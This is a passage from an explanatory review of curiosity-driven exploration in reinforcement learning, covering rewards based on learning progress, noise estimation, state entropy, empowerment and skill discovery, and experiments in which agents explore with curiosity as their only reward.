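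They tested this reward in three tasks: measuring an unknown function, breaking a code in the game Mastermind, and working out the rules by which potions transform stones. In Mastermind without noise, rewarding surprise worked nearly as well as training directly for the task. When they added a colour that scrambled the feedback, the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than one choosing at random. The agent rewarded for later improvement still did well. So did an agent rewarded for improvement on the observation just made, perhaps because the sequence model weighs each new observation against all the earlier ones, so each new random result changes its prediction less and less.

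In all three tasks, the result of an action depends on the action and a hidden fact, but not on where the agent is. This matters because Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that in more general environments, no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions is guaranteed to equal the information gain on average. One reason is that an observation can help to predict the next one without revealing anything new about the rules. For example, knowing which room a robot is in helps to predict what it will see next. The method also can't compute its rewards until the episode ends.

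### Information gain and disagreement

Another approach rewards information gain directly:

information gain = uncertainty about the rules before an observation − uncertainty after it

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that this reward fades to zero as data accumulate, even in a noisy environment. The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of fixed width and that the model can represent the true rules. The fading can be slow. For one standard type of statistical model trained on passively collected data, the proven bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of input dimensions and α a measure of how smooth the rules are. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data when d/α is 2, and about 4,000 times as much when it is 10.

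The main cost is computational. The agent needs a probability distribution over all the possible settings of its model, which is impractical to calculate exactly for a large neural network. It also learns the information gain only after the event, which is too late for planning. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately to predict the same thing. The expected information gain is then approximately

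entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

where entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If half the networks are certain of heads and half are certain of tails, the averaged prediction is 50:50, with an entropy of one bit. Each individual prediction has an entropy of zero, so the reward is one bit. If every network predicts 50:50, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. A simpler version uses the variance of the networks' predictions. Five networks predicting 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give a reward of 0.08, and five that all predict 0.5 give zero.

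An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run the model. Networks that have seen only a few coin flips may also arrive at different estimates, and the agent keeps getting reward from the coin until those estimates converge.

### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

An *aleatoric mapping agent*, the method that Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed, needs only one network with two outputs. One output predicts the next observation and the other predicts how far off that prediction will be. The reward is

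squared error − η × predicted variance

where η (eta) sets how strongly the noise estimate counts. With η = 1, the coin room has an error of 0.25 and a predicted variance of 0.25, so it earns nothing. In a grid of four or six rooms where one action scrambled about half of the agent's view, the noise hardly affected this agent, while an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places.

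Predicting the variance takes less computation than using an ensemble, but the estimate can include error that the agent could still learn to remove. This is because training pushes the predicted variance to match the size of the actual errors, whatever causes them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not cleanly separate learnable error from noise, and that its estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent spends much of its time.

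Penalising noise can also keep an agent out of a noisy corridor that leads somewhere useful. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) addresses this with the reward

learnable uncertainty − λ log(1 + excess noise / σ₀²)

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty and σ₀² is the level below which noise hardly counts. The excess is the estimated noise minus a multiple of the learnable uncertainty that lies a few steps ahead, and it cannot fall below zero. If the corridor leads to enough that the agent can learn, the penalty disappears.

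### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a form of learning progress called *Learning Progress Monitoring* (LPM). A world model predicts the next observation, and a separate error model learns how large the errors of the world model's previous version typically were in each situation. The reward is

expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

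Because of the logarithm, equal proportional cuts in error earn the same reward. Cutting the error from 0.6 to 0.4 earns about 0.41, and so does cutting it from 0.27 to 0.18. The method also scores the current version of the model on an observation before training on it, which avoids the false progress in the coin example. Hou and colleagues prove that under simplified assumptions, including bell-curve noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They describe the reward as rising and falling with information gain, but a lower bound does not guarantee this.

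The first test of LPM used handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's rewards took about 400 steps to do so and were higher for the random digits for a while. ETD, which rewards distance in time from earlier states, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits throughout.

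The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, LPM visited 1,434 places on average. It visited 1,340 when the agent's view was replaced with a random photograph whenever it stood still. LPM had the best coverage in both cases, but ETD covered slightly more of the maze when there was no noise.

The table shows results from a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Each number is the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that an agent reached, averaged over five runs. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

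| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| ETD | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME (a bonus based on the distance between states) | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise lowered LPM's score the least, but four other methods scored higher than LPM without noise. Its six-point lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, since LPM's scores had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points across the five runs.

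In Atari games, LPM had the highest score in four of six comparisons. In *Space Invaders*, noise reduced LPM's score by 3.9%, while EME scored highest without noise but lost its entire score when noise was added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began scoring within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. LPM needs about as much computation as an aleatoric mapping agent and much less than an ensemble.

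### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a different goal, which is to reduce the model's total error on everything the agent has seen so far. Checking every past event after each update would be far too slow. They show that if the agent doesn't discount future rewards, the improvements on each event add up to a simple difference:

reward = current error − error at the end of training

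In the two-room example, the first visit to the maze earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the coin room earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Unlike learning progress, which depends on how fast the agent is learning, this reward depends on how much it still has to learn. The final error is unknown during training, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the error that remains. Learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it, so the critic can become accurate long before the world model does.

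Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the world model's average error on the learnable left half after 35,000 steps and the share of time the agent spent there late in training. All results are averages over five runs.

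| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, true noise level supplied | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table as critic | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
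| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error went into the noisy half of the environment and stayed there. How well random network distillation (RND) worked depended on its input, because positions become familiar with repeated visits, unlike random pixels. Rewarding one-step learning progress worked less well than moving at random, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to false rewards from noisy cells. By step 400, the neural critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true noise level.

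The visit-count result is harder to explain. The researchers say the visit-count agent wasted time on noise, yet it spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent and ended with more than twice the error. Random movement was also an unusually strong baseline, because the grid had no obstacles and the learnable half began next to the starting cell. It would do much worse in a maze. Bhaskara and Wang left out ensembles because they wanted to test only rewards that need a single world model.

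### Artificial noise and weak models

These experiments show that several rewards can lead an agent away from sources of pure noise, but not that the noisy-TV problem is solved. The digit test has no agent making choices, so it shows only that a reward fades. In the grid, every cell is either perfectly learnable or completely random, while real observations often mix the two. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method outside the grid. The evidence for LPM is broader, but the researchers added the noise to its tests themselves, usually as random images or numbers unrelated to the rest of the environment.

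Results also vary between tests. Noise barely affected the aleatoric mapping agent in its developers' grid of rooms, but reduced its coverage by 60% in Hou and colleagues' car task. The problem may not appear in standard benchmarks. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of it in their games, so they built the maze with the television. In Keller and colleagues' comparison, plain prediction error did especially well in *Craftax*, a version of *Crafter*. Across nine settings, its average gain was 17.7%, close to the 19.8% for ensemble disagreement.

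Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can get stuck even when the environment isn't random, because its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple or its view of the environment is incomplete. Suppose a lamp is on whenever a switch in another room is up, and something flips the switch while the agent is away. If the agent can't see the switch, it can't predict whether the lamp will be on when it returns, so a reward for prediction error will keep drawing it back.

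Learning progress and Curiosity-Critic can free the agent in this case, but the agent may give up on something that a better model could learn. Bhaskara and Wang accept this because the critic's estimate includes any error that this particular model can't remove. They regard avoiding places with such error as an efficient use of a limited model. The proof that information gain fades doesn't apply here, because it assumes a model that can represent the true rules.

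An agent can also stay away from something it could learn if its critic overestimates the noise there. The agent then has little reason to go back, so the estimate may stay wrong unless random moves take the agent there or the critic learns from similar places. If the critic underestimates the noise, the agent keeps earning reward there and returns, and the extra visits correct the estimate.

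## How can agents be rewarded for variety and control?

Learning progress, ensembles and critics are ways to make prediction error a better guide to what an agent can learn. Other intrinsic rewards replace prediction error with measures of variety or control. *State entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits over the possible states, and *empowerment* measures how much its choice of action can influence what happens next. *Skill discovery* rewards an agent for behaviours that an observer could tell apart. In a house, a robot rewarded for state entropy would tour every room, and one rewarded for empowerment would tend to wait in a hallway with many doors. A robot rewarded for skill discovery might learn a separate routine for each room.

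### Spreading visits evenly

Suppose a robot lives in a maze of four cells, and p(s) is the share of its time that it spends in cell s. The entropy of its visits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where the sum runs over all the cells. If the robot spends a quarter of its time in each cell, the entropy is 2 bits, the most that four cells allow. If it spends 97% of its time in one cell and 1% in each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The robot has visited every cell in both cases, so a map of the places it has been would not show the difference.

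Entropy describes the whole pattern of visits, but a learning algorithm needs a reward for each step. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) solves this in rounds. In each round, the algorithm estimates how often the agent visits each state, then rewards each state according to how much the entropy would rise if the agent visited it more often. Apart from a constant, this reward is −log₂ p(s). In the uneven example, it is 0.04 for the crowded cell and 6.6 for each of the others.

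A policy trained on that reward might go to one neglected cell and stay there, leaving the agent's visits just as uneven as before. The algorithm therefore keeps all its earlier policies and adds the new one to the mixture with a small weight. The agent's visits even out across the mixture, even if each policy mostly visits one cell.

Like count bonuses, this approach runs into trouble with camera images, which rarely repeat. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, instead measured how far each image lies from similar ones. In their method, *Active Pre-Training* (APT), an encoder learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. The reward is

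log(1 + average of dᵐ over the k nearest neighbours)

where d is the distance to a neighbour in a sample of the agent's stored experience, and m is the number of features. With two features, an image whose neighbours all lie at a distance of 0.1 earns 0.01, and one whose neighbours lie at a distance of 3 earns 2.3. The agent therefore has a reason to go where its past experience is sparse. *K-Myriad* (2026), which is about groups of agents exploring in parallel, notes that the standard nearest-neighbour estimate approaches the true entropy as the sample grows.

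Another option is to sort the states into bins and compute the entropy of the bins, but this ignores how far apart the bins are. *SUN* (2026) gives an example of two patterns of visits that have the same binned entropy, log 9, although their nearest-neighbour estimates differ by more than 3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In its experiments, the agents reached so few of the possible bins that nearly every occupied bin held a single visit, so the binned entropy showed only how many bins an agent had reached.

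A nearest-neighbour reward depends on what the encoder represents. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), an APT agent played the survival game *Crafter* and ended with lower state entropy than the other trained agents, although its reward was meant to increase entropy. This may be because the researchers measured entropy over what the player was facing and carrying, while the reward used distances between image features, which may reflect other things, such as scenery.

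### When coverage is not worth having

An agent cannot cover every state in a large environment. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) point out in *METRA* that a robot trying to do so may keep finding new combinations of joint angles forever without exploring its surroundings. If each of the 29 numbers describing a simulated ant robot could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁹ states. In their experiments, methods that aim for coverage or a complete model of the environment failed to cover the ant's state space.

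An agent can also achieve perfect coverage without learning anything useful. Viteri and colleagues built a three-state environment in which one opening action reveals an unknown rule. Every policy that maximises state entropy ignores that action, goes to a random state and stays there. The state differs from run to run, so visits are spread out on average, but the agent hardly moves within a run. Computing entropy separately for each run would penalise staying put, but it wouldn't reward the agent for learning the rule.

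### Keeping options open

A robot in the middle of an open floor can move to any of four neighbouring cells. In a corner, two of its four moves run into a wall and leave it where it is. Empowerment measures this difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, based on *channel capacity*, the maximum amount of information that a communication channel can carry. The agent's action A is the message sent, and the next state S′ is the message received:

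empowerment of s = maximum over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before the action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the ways of dividing probability among the actions.

In the middle of the floor, the four actions have four distinct outcomes, so the empowerment is 2 bits. In the corner, two of the actions are blocked and have the same outcome, so there are only three outcomes and the empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The robot can reach that maximum by choosing each open direction a third of the time and each blocked one a sixth of the time, which makes the three outcomes equally likely. Choosing all four directions equally often would give only 1.5 bits.

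A noisy television that the agent cannot influence provides 0 bits of empowerment. Knowing the action doesn't make the next picture any less uncertain, so the two terms cancel. If the agent has a button that switches to a random new channel, it gains 1 bit from the choice of whether to press it. A remote control with a separate button for each of 100 channels provides 6.6 bits.

Measuring empowerment only one step ahead can miss an agent's influence. Belikov describes an environment that shows nothing after the first of two choices, then shows 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. One-step empowerment is zero throughout, because neither choice on its own affects what the agent sees. Two-step empowerment, which treats the pair of choices as one message, is 1 bit.

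When actions have no random effects and the number of states is finite, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Two moves can end in nine cells on an open floor (3.17 bits), but only six from a corner (2.58 bits). An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore tends to move away from walls and dead ends. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) interprets the measure as an agent's preparedness.

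When the probabilities of all outcomes are known, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by repeatedly adjusting how often each action is chosen. It becomes impractical for long sequences of actions. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. With four actions, there are more than a million ten-step sequences.

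Belikov describes a cheaper estimate, which uses an inverse model like the one in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The reward is

log q(action | before, after) − log π(action | before)

where q is the probability that the inverse model assigns to the action taken, and π is the probability with which the policy chose it. If the agent picks evenly among four actions and the inverse model always identifies the right one, the reward is 2 bits. On average, this reward never exceeds the true empowerment, so a poor inverse model makes the agent seem less in control than it is.

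### Control over things that do not matter

Belikov's main objection to empowerment is that an agent can keep using something easy to control, which he calls "camping on a toy". For example, a robot with a notebook could write random letters in it indefinitely. A page of 100 letters from a 26-letter alphabet can record 470 bits of the robot's choices, even if the text is gibberish.

Belikov doubts that a better formula can solve this, because all the information-based rewards he reviews have a similar weakness. He proposes changing the environment instead. If every action used energy and the robot's movements became unreliable when its energy was low, its empowerment would fall, giving it a reason to leave the notebook and recharge. Other agents could disturb it or compete for the notebook, though they might also each stay with a toy of their own. Belikov presents these ideas as experiments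 to run, so he has not yet shown that agents would behave this way.

A further question is whether an empowered agent is ready for useful tasks. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish being in control from exerting control. In their example, a hiker who climbs to a mountain's peak and stays there has *potential empowerment*, because many trails lead down from it. Choosing among those trails and following them is *effective empowerment*. Ji and colleagues prove that states with high potential empowerment are central, meaning that the agent can produce a wide range of futures from them.

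In environments with a finite set of states, greater potential empowerment provably guarantees a higher minimum ability to adapt to a new task, if the task's rewards are equally likely to favour any direction. The guarantee fails when some kinds of task are more likely than others, and an empowered state may then not help at all. In continuous environments, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the ability to adapt is arbitrarily small. An agent that can set a dial to a million positions has a lot of influence when measured in bits, but it gains little if nearly all the positions have the same practical effect.

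### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Empowerment tells an agent where it would have many options, but not how to use them. Skill discovery trains the options themselves. The best-known method is *DIAYN*, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a code number at random and gives it to the policy, which follows that code until the episode ends. A second network, the *discriminator*, sees each state the agent reaches and guesses which code the policy was given. The agent's reward is

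log q(skill | state) − log p(skill)

where q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct code, and p is the probability with which the algorithm picks that code.

With ten equally likely skills, p(skill) is 0.1. If the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of 1, the reward is ln 1 − ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats, the maximum. At a probability of 0.5 the reward is 1.61 nats, and at 0.1, which is chance, it is 0. Subtracting log p(skill) makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance. Without that term, the reward could never rise above zero, and the agent would do best to end each episode as soon as possible.

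The agent learns to reach states that make its skill easy for the discriminator to recognise, while the discriminator learns which states each skill tends to reach. The discriminator is given states but not actions, so that actions with no visible effect, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it, don't count as different skills. DIAYN also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. This should push skills apart, because the discriminator would often confuse skills that move randomly through neighbouring states.

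Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. When Eysenbach and colleagues started the agent in a narrow hallway, its skills overlapped there and separated once they reached the large room beyond. The agent can accept low rewards in the hallway to get higher ones later.

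An earlier method, *variational intrinsic control*, also learned how often to practise each skill. In Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, it soon practised only a handful, because skills that were already distinctive got more practice and the rest never improved. DIAYN gives every skill an equal chance of being practised. The researchers report that the random seed had no noticeable effect on the skills learned, and that the skills grew more diverse during training in all five runs they compared. This suggests that the reward reliably produces varied skills. It does not show what an agent would tend to do if it could choose its own skills, because the algorithm picks which one to practise.

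### Different, but barely moving

A discriminator can identify skills with high confidence even when they hardly differ. Belikov gives the example of an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and divides it into slices, one for each skill. The agent can earn the full reward a short way from the centre, because its direction already identifies the skill. Similarly, a robot arm could earn the full reward by waving in ten recognisable patterns without touching anything.

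Exploring may even reduce the agent's reward. In a familiar place, the discriminator may identify the skill with certainty, which gives the agent a reward of 2.30 nats when there are ten skills. In a new place, its predictions are no better than chance, so the reward may be close to zero until the discriminator has trained on enough examples. Liu and Abbeel make a similar criticism of several skill-discovery methods, and *COLLIE* (2026) notes that maximising the information shared by skills and states can produce static behaviour.

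Eysenbach and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the discriminator only the features that matter. If it receives only the ant's centre of mass, the ant cannot earn reward by holding its legs in different poses. This improved results in a navigation task, but a designer must know which features are useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *DADS*, a 2020 method for learning skills that are both distinguishable and predictable in their effects. Predictable skills are easier to plan with, but they may not take the agent far from its starting point.

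*METRA*, the method that Park and colleagues proposed, rewards distance as well as difference. Its encoder φ (phi) places every state on an abstract map, where neighbouring states can be at most one unit apart. Two places can therefore be far apart on the map only if it takes many steps to travel between them. Each skill z is a direction on the map, and the reward for a step from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

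which is the distance moved in that direction. If z points east and a step moves the agent 0.8 units east and 0.3 north, the reward is 0.8. A robot that waves a leg and returns to the same pose ends up at the same point on the map, so its gains and losses cancel. Leaving discounting aside, a robot that keeps moving east for 100 steps can earn up to 100.

This reward also works with images, because the number of steps between two places does not depend on how they look. According to Park and colleagues, METRA was the first method to discover varied ways for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots to move, using images and no task reward. But in Keller and colleagues' comparison, skill-discovery and empowerment methods did much worse than other methods in image-based transfer tests, while state-entropy methods still did well.

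Park and colleagues attribute METRA's success to replacing shared information with a measure that takes distance into account. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024). They show that METRA trains its encoder in nearly the same way as a standard method for estimating shared information. Its policy reward also corresponds to shared information plus an exploration bonus, because METRA leaves out a term that discourages exploration in earlier methods. They used this analysis to build a simpler method, *contrastive successor features*, which performed about as well as METRA on six robot-control tasks. Both groups agree that rewarding distinguishability alone gives an agent too little reason to explore, but they differ on why METRA's reward works.

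### Where useful variety comes from

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that maximising shared information organises behaviours into separate skills, but something else has to generate the behaviours. The DIAYN method relies on unguided exploration, RGSD uses recorded reference motions, and SDAX uses task rewards for movements such as leaping and climbing. The paper's own method has agents play competitive games against each other. A person can then control a character by selecting from the resulting skills.

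These methods give up some generality to get more useful skills. An agent guided by competitive games is likely to learn strategic movements but may never discover behaviours that have no use in a contest. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), goes further by learning its skills while it learns the task. METRA and contrastive successor features usually learn skills first and then train a controller to choose among them. Wayfarer's choices in the game affect which skills it discovers, and those skills affect what it can do next.

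### Using skills to find empowering places

Skills also provide a way to estimate empowerment in environments too large for exact calculation. If an agent at a workbench can carry out eight equally likely skills whose results never overlap, its empowerment there is at least log₂ 8, or 3 bits. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called SEE, which trains one policy to carry out skills and another to reach places where many distinguishable skills are possible. In each training episode, the second policy takes the agent to a place, and the first then carries out a random skill from there. SEE estimates empowerment from how well a classifier can identify the skill from its results, and uses that estimate to reward the policy that chose the place.

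After a billion steps in *Crafter*, SEE consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier result for an intrinsic reward, from the study that introduced temporal contrastive curiosity, was about 5.5 after the same amount of training. SEE's agents gathered materials, made tools and avoided or killed enemies. Early in training, they also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft more complex things, so survival alone does not explain SEE's behaviour. The paper's examples of shelters and other behaviours each come from a single seed, so they are better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often they do it.

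In *Crafter*, the designers also chose to measure empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because including health would have rewarded skills that lowered it. This choice steers the agent towards gathering and crafting, which many of the achievements require, so it may account for part of SEE's lead.

In a test with a simulated ant and a ball, the ant's behaviour depended on which variables SEE used to measure empowerment. When SEE used all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the centre of the arena and stayed there. When it used only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. With two older empowerment methods, VIM and LatentGCE, the ant barely moved when all 42 numbers were used and did not consistently get near the ball when only the ball's position was used.

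## What do agents do when curiosity is their only reward?

To find out which behaviours an intrinsic reward produces by itself, researchers remove the extrinsic reward and record what the agent does. These agents are rewarded for winning, scoring or finishing something only if doing so also brings surprise, novelty or control. Some still learn to play video games well, and others repeatedly jump off a simulated cliff.

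### A robot on a play mat

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes the *Playground Experiment*, which placed a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could knock with its leg. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite. It controlled these movements by choosing five numbers: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of the swing, and one for the depth of the crouch. Its sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. Random movements would have taught it little, because most of them changed nothing. Even a well-aimed swing registered only if the robot was also facing the toy.

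The robot's reward was learning progress. Its algorithm began by treating all possible actions as one category. As data accumulated, it split them into smaller categories, trained a separate predictor for each and tracked how quickly each predictor's error was falling. It mostly chose actions from the category whose predictor was improving fastest.

In one run, the robot's behaviour changed in this order:

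1. It made all kinds of movement equally often and rarely hit a toy.
2. It stopped biting and swinging its leg, and only looked around.
3. It bit in all directions, without facing the toy that it could bite.
4. It swung its leg, again without facing the right toy.
5. It moved its head in a narrow area around one of the toys, which kept leaving its view and coming back.
6. It bit the right toy, often successfully.
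7. It knocked the other toy, often successfully.

Looking around involves two of the five numbers, biting three and leg swings four, so the robot took up these activities in order of complexity. Nobody programmed this order, but the designers chose the movements and the number of settings for each, which affected how hard each one was to learn. They also made the robot wait about a second after every action for the toys to come to rest, so it never had to plan ahead.

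Because a run with the real robot could take nearly a day, the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and repeated the experiment 200 times. Every simulated robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and 78% went through a period of repeatedly knocking the other toy. In most runs, the robot tried each movement without the right toy before trying it with the right one. Only 34% of the runs followed the full pattern, in which the robot first looked around, then made misdirected bites and swings, and then made successful ones. The runs varied enough that a single one would have been a poor guide to what the algorithm usually produces. One robot concentrated on leg swings before bites, and another was already hitting the right toy with its leg before it had concentrated on anything else.

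In his 2018 review, Oudeyer describes another version with a second robot, which imitated any sound the learner made while facing it. The learner first made sounds at a toy elephant, which did not respond, and tried to hit the other robot, which was out of reach. Later it typically grasped the elephant, then knocked a hanging toy and finally made sounds towards the other robot. Oudeyer warns that an observer could mistake such orderly stages for a built-in programme of maturation. Runs with the same algorithm and settings could still swap stages or lead to quite different behaviour. He attributes this variation to chance, small physical differences and the fact that the behaviour can settle into several patterns.

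Later work found a similar progression in a humanoid robot that chose its own goals according to learning progress. The robot concentrated on moving its hand, which over a few hours led it to discover two joysticks, then a toy crane that the joysticks controlled, and finally a ball that the crane could push.

In a simpler simulation, the pitch of the robot's sounds determined whether a toy's behaviour was easy to predict, harder but learnable, or impossible to predict. Over 100 repetitions, a robot rewarded for learning progress learned the harder but learnable part about 2.6 times faster than one acting at random. A robot that chose the actions with the largest expected prediction error spent its time on situations from which it learned little.

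### An agent that turned to objects

Rewarding an agent for prediction error can also make its behaviour develop in ordered stages. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent that learned from camera images. The agent was a sphere that could turn and move around a room 10 metres square, which held one or two objects such as cones and cylinders. It could push or twist any object in view within two metres.

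The agent had two neural networks. Haber and colleagues call the first a *world model*. In the main version, it was an inverse model like the one in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which guesses the agent's action from the images before and after it. The second, the *self-model*, predicted how large the world model's errors would be over the next several steps for any action the agent might take. The agent favoured actions with large predicted errors.

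At first, the agent mostly moved itself around, much like an agent acting at random. The world model's errors fell as it learned the effects of this motion. They then rose again because the agent had turned to the objects, whose movements were harder to predict. Eventually, the agent had an object in view and within reach in about 60% of frames. This share rose much less or not at all for comparison agents that acted at random or had untrained image encoders.

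With two objects in the room, the agent went through a further stage in which it gathered both and played with them together. This stage appeared reliably when the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but not when it predicted 5. It also did not appear in a version whose reward came from predicting future image features, even with the longer horizon. The room and the general idea were the same in each case, so the kind of play depended on details that a phrase like "rewarded for prediction error" leaves out.

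Rewarding an agent for its inverse model's errors creates another version of the noisy-TV problem. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard the agent presses. The images therefore don't reveal the force, and no training can remove the world model's errors. Doing this repeatedly would still count as playing with an object in the 60% figure. Haber and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they also report that their agent's world model became better at predicting how objects move than several comparison models, which suggests that much of the play was informative.

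### Fifty-four environments without a score

The play mat and the simulated room were small places that researchers had built for play. In the study that included the television maze, Burda and colleagues tested curiosity on a much larger scale. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated-robot tasks and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no points and no signal that a game had ended. Their reward was the error of a forward model, and the researchers used the game score only to measure the results.

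The curious agent outscored an agent playing at random in 75% of the Atari games (about 36) when it used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when it used features from a fixed random network. Inverse-model features did better than random ones in 55% of the games, so learning the features helped only slightly. When the forward model had to predict raw pixels, the agent did badly everywhere.

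An agent driven only by curiosity can score well in *Breakout*, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks and each brick disappears when hit. As the agent removes bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. If the agent runs out of lives, the complete wall comes back, which it has already seen many times. It can therefore earn more curiosity reward by keeping the ball in play, which also earns points.

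In two-player *Pong*, curious agents controlled both paddles, and neither was rewarded for scoring. Their rallies grew longer during training until they exceeded a limit in the game's software, which stopped responding and began to cycle through background colours. In one of the robot tasks, an agent with a single paddle and two balls learned to intercept and strike the balls. In the other, a four-legged ant developed a movement like walking. The researchers found this movement hard to measure because the task's score counted distance along a track, and a curious ant could go in any direction.

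Curiosity-driven agents also explored more with more training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game explored much more than one trained on 128. It discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

In some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens when points have little to do with exploring, or when the agent explores inefficiently. They attribute the good results elsewhere partly to game design. Designers who want to keep players interested tend to put new things where a player who makes progress will find them, so an agent that seeks novelty often scores points too. The 75% figure therefore partly reflects how commercial video games are designed. Random play is also a low standard, although in some games the curious agents came close to agents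 trained on the score itself.

A game score measures exploration only indirectly. Viteri and colleagues propose a more direct measure that compares policies by how well the experience they collect can substitute for the experience other policies would have collected. An agent could explore well by this measure in *Ice Hockey* and still lose every match.

The study found no sign of the noisy-TV problem in its games, but the problem appeared soon afterwards when Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation (RND) against a reward for forward-model error in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent rewarded for forward-model error, which also received points, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. This version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether one more step would take it through, and the error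 there never went away. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

### When dying is merely boring

An agent rewarded only for curiosity receives no direct penalty for dying in a game. How cautious it becomes depends on what it can still discover after dying and whether its learning algorithm counts those later discoveries.

Suppose an agent can try a difficult jump, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise kills it. A successful jump leads to an unexplored area worth 10 in future curiosity reward. Playing safe is worth 4. After a death, the game restarts, and the novelty still available is worth 3. If the algorithm treats death as the end of all reward, the jump is worth

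0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

and the agent plays safe. If reward continues after the restart, the jump is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1

and the agent jumps. The game and the curiosity formula are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether the algorithm treats curiosity as *episodic*, with returns that stop at "game over", or *non-episodic*, with returns that carry on into the next game.

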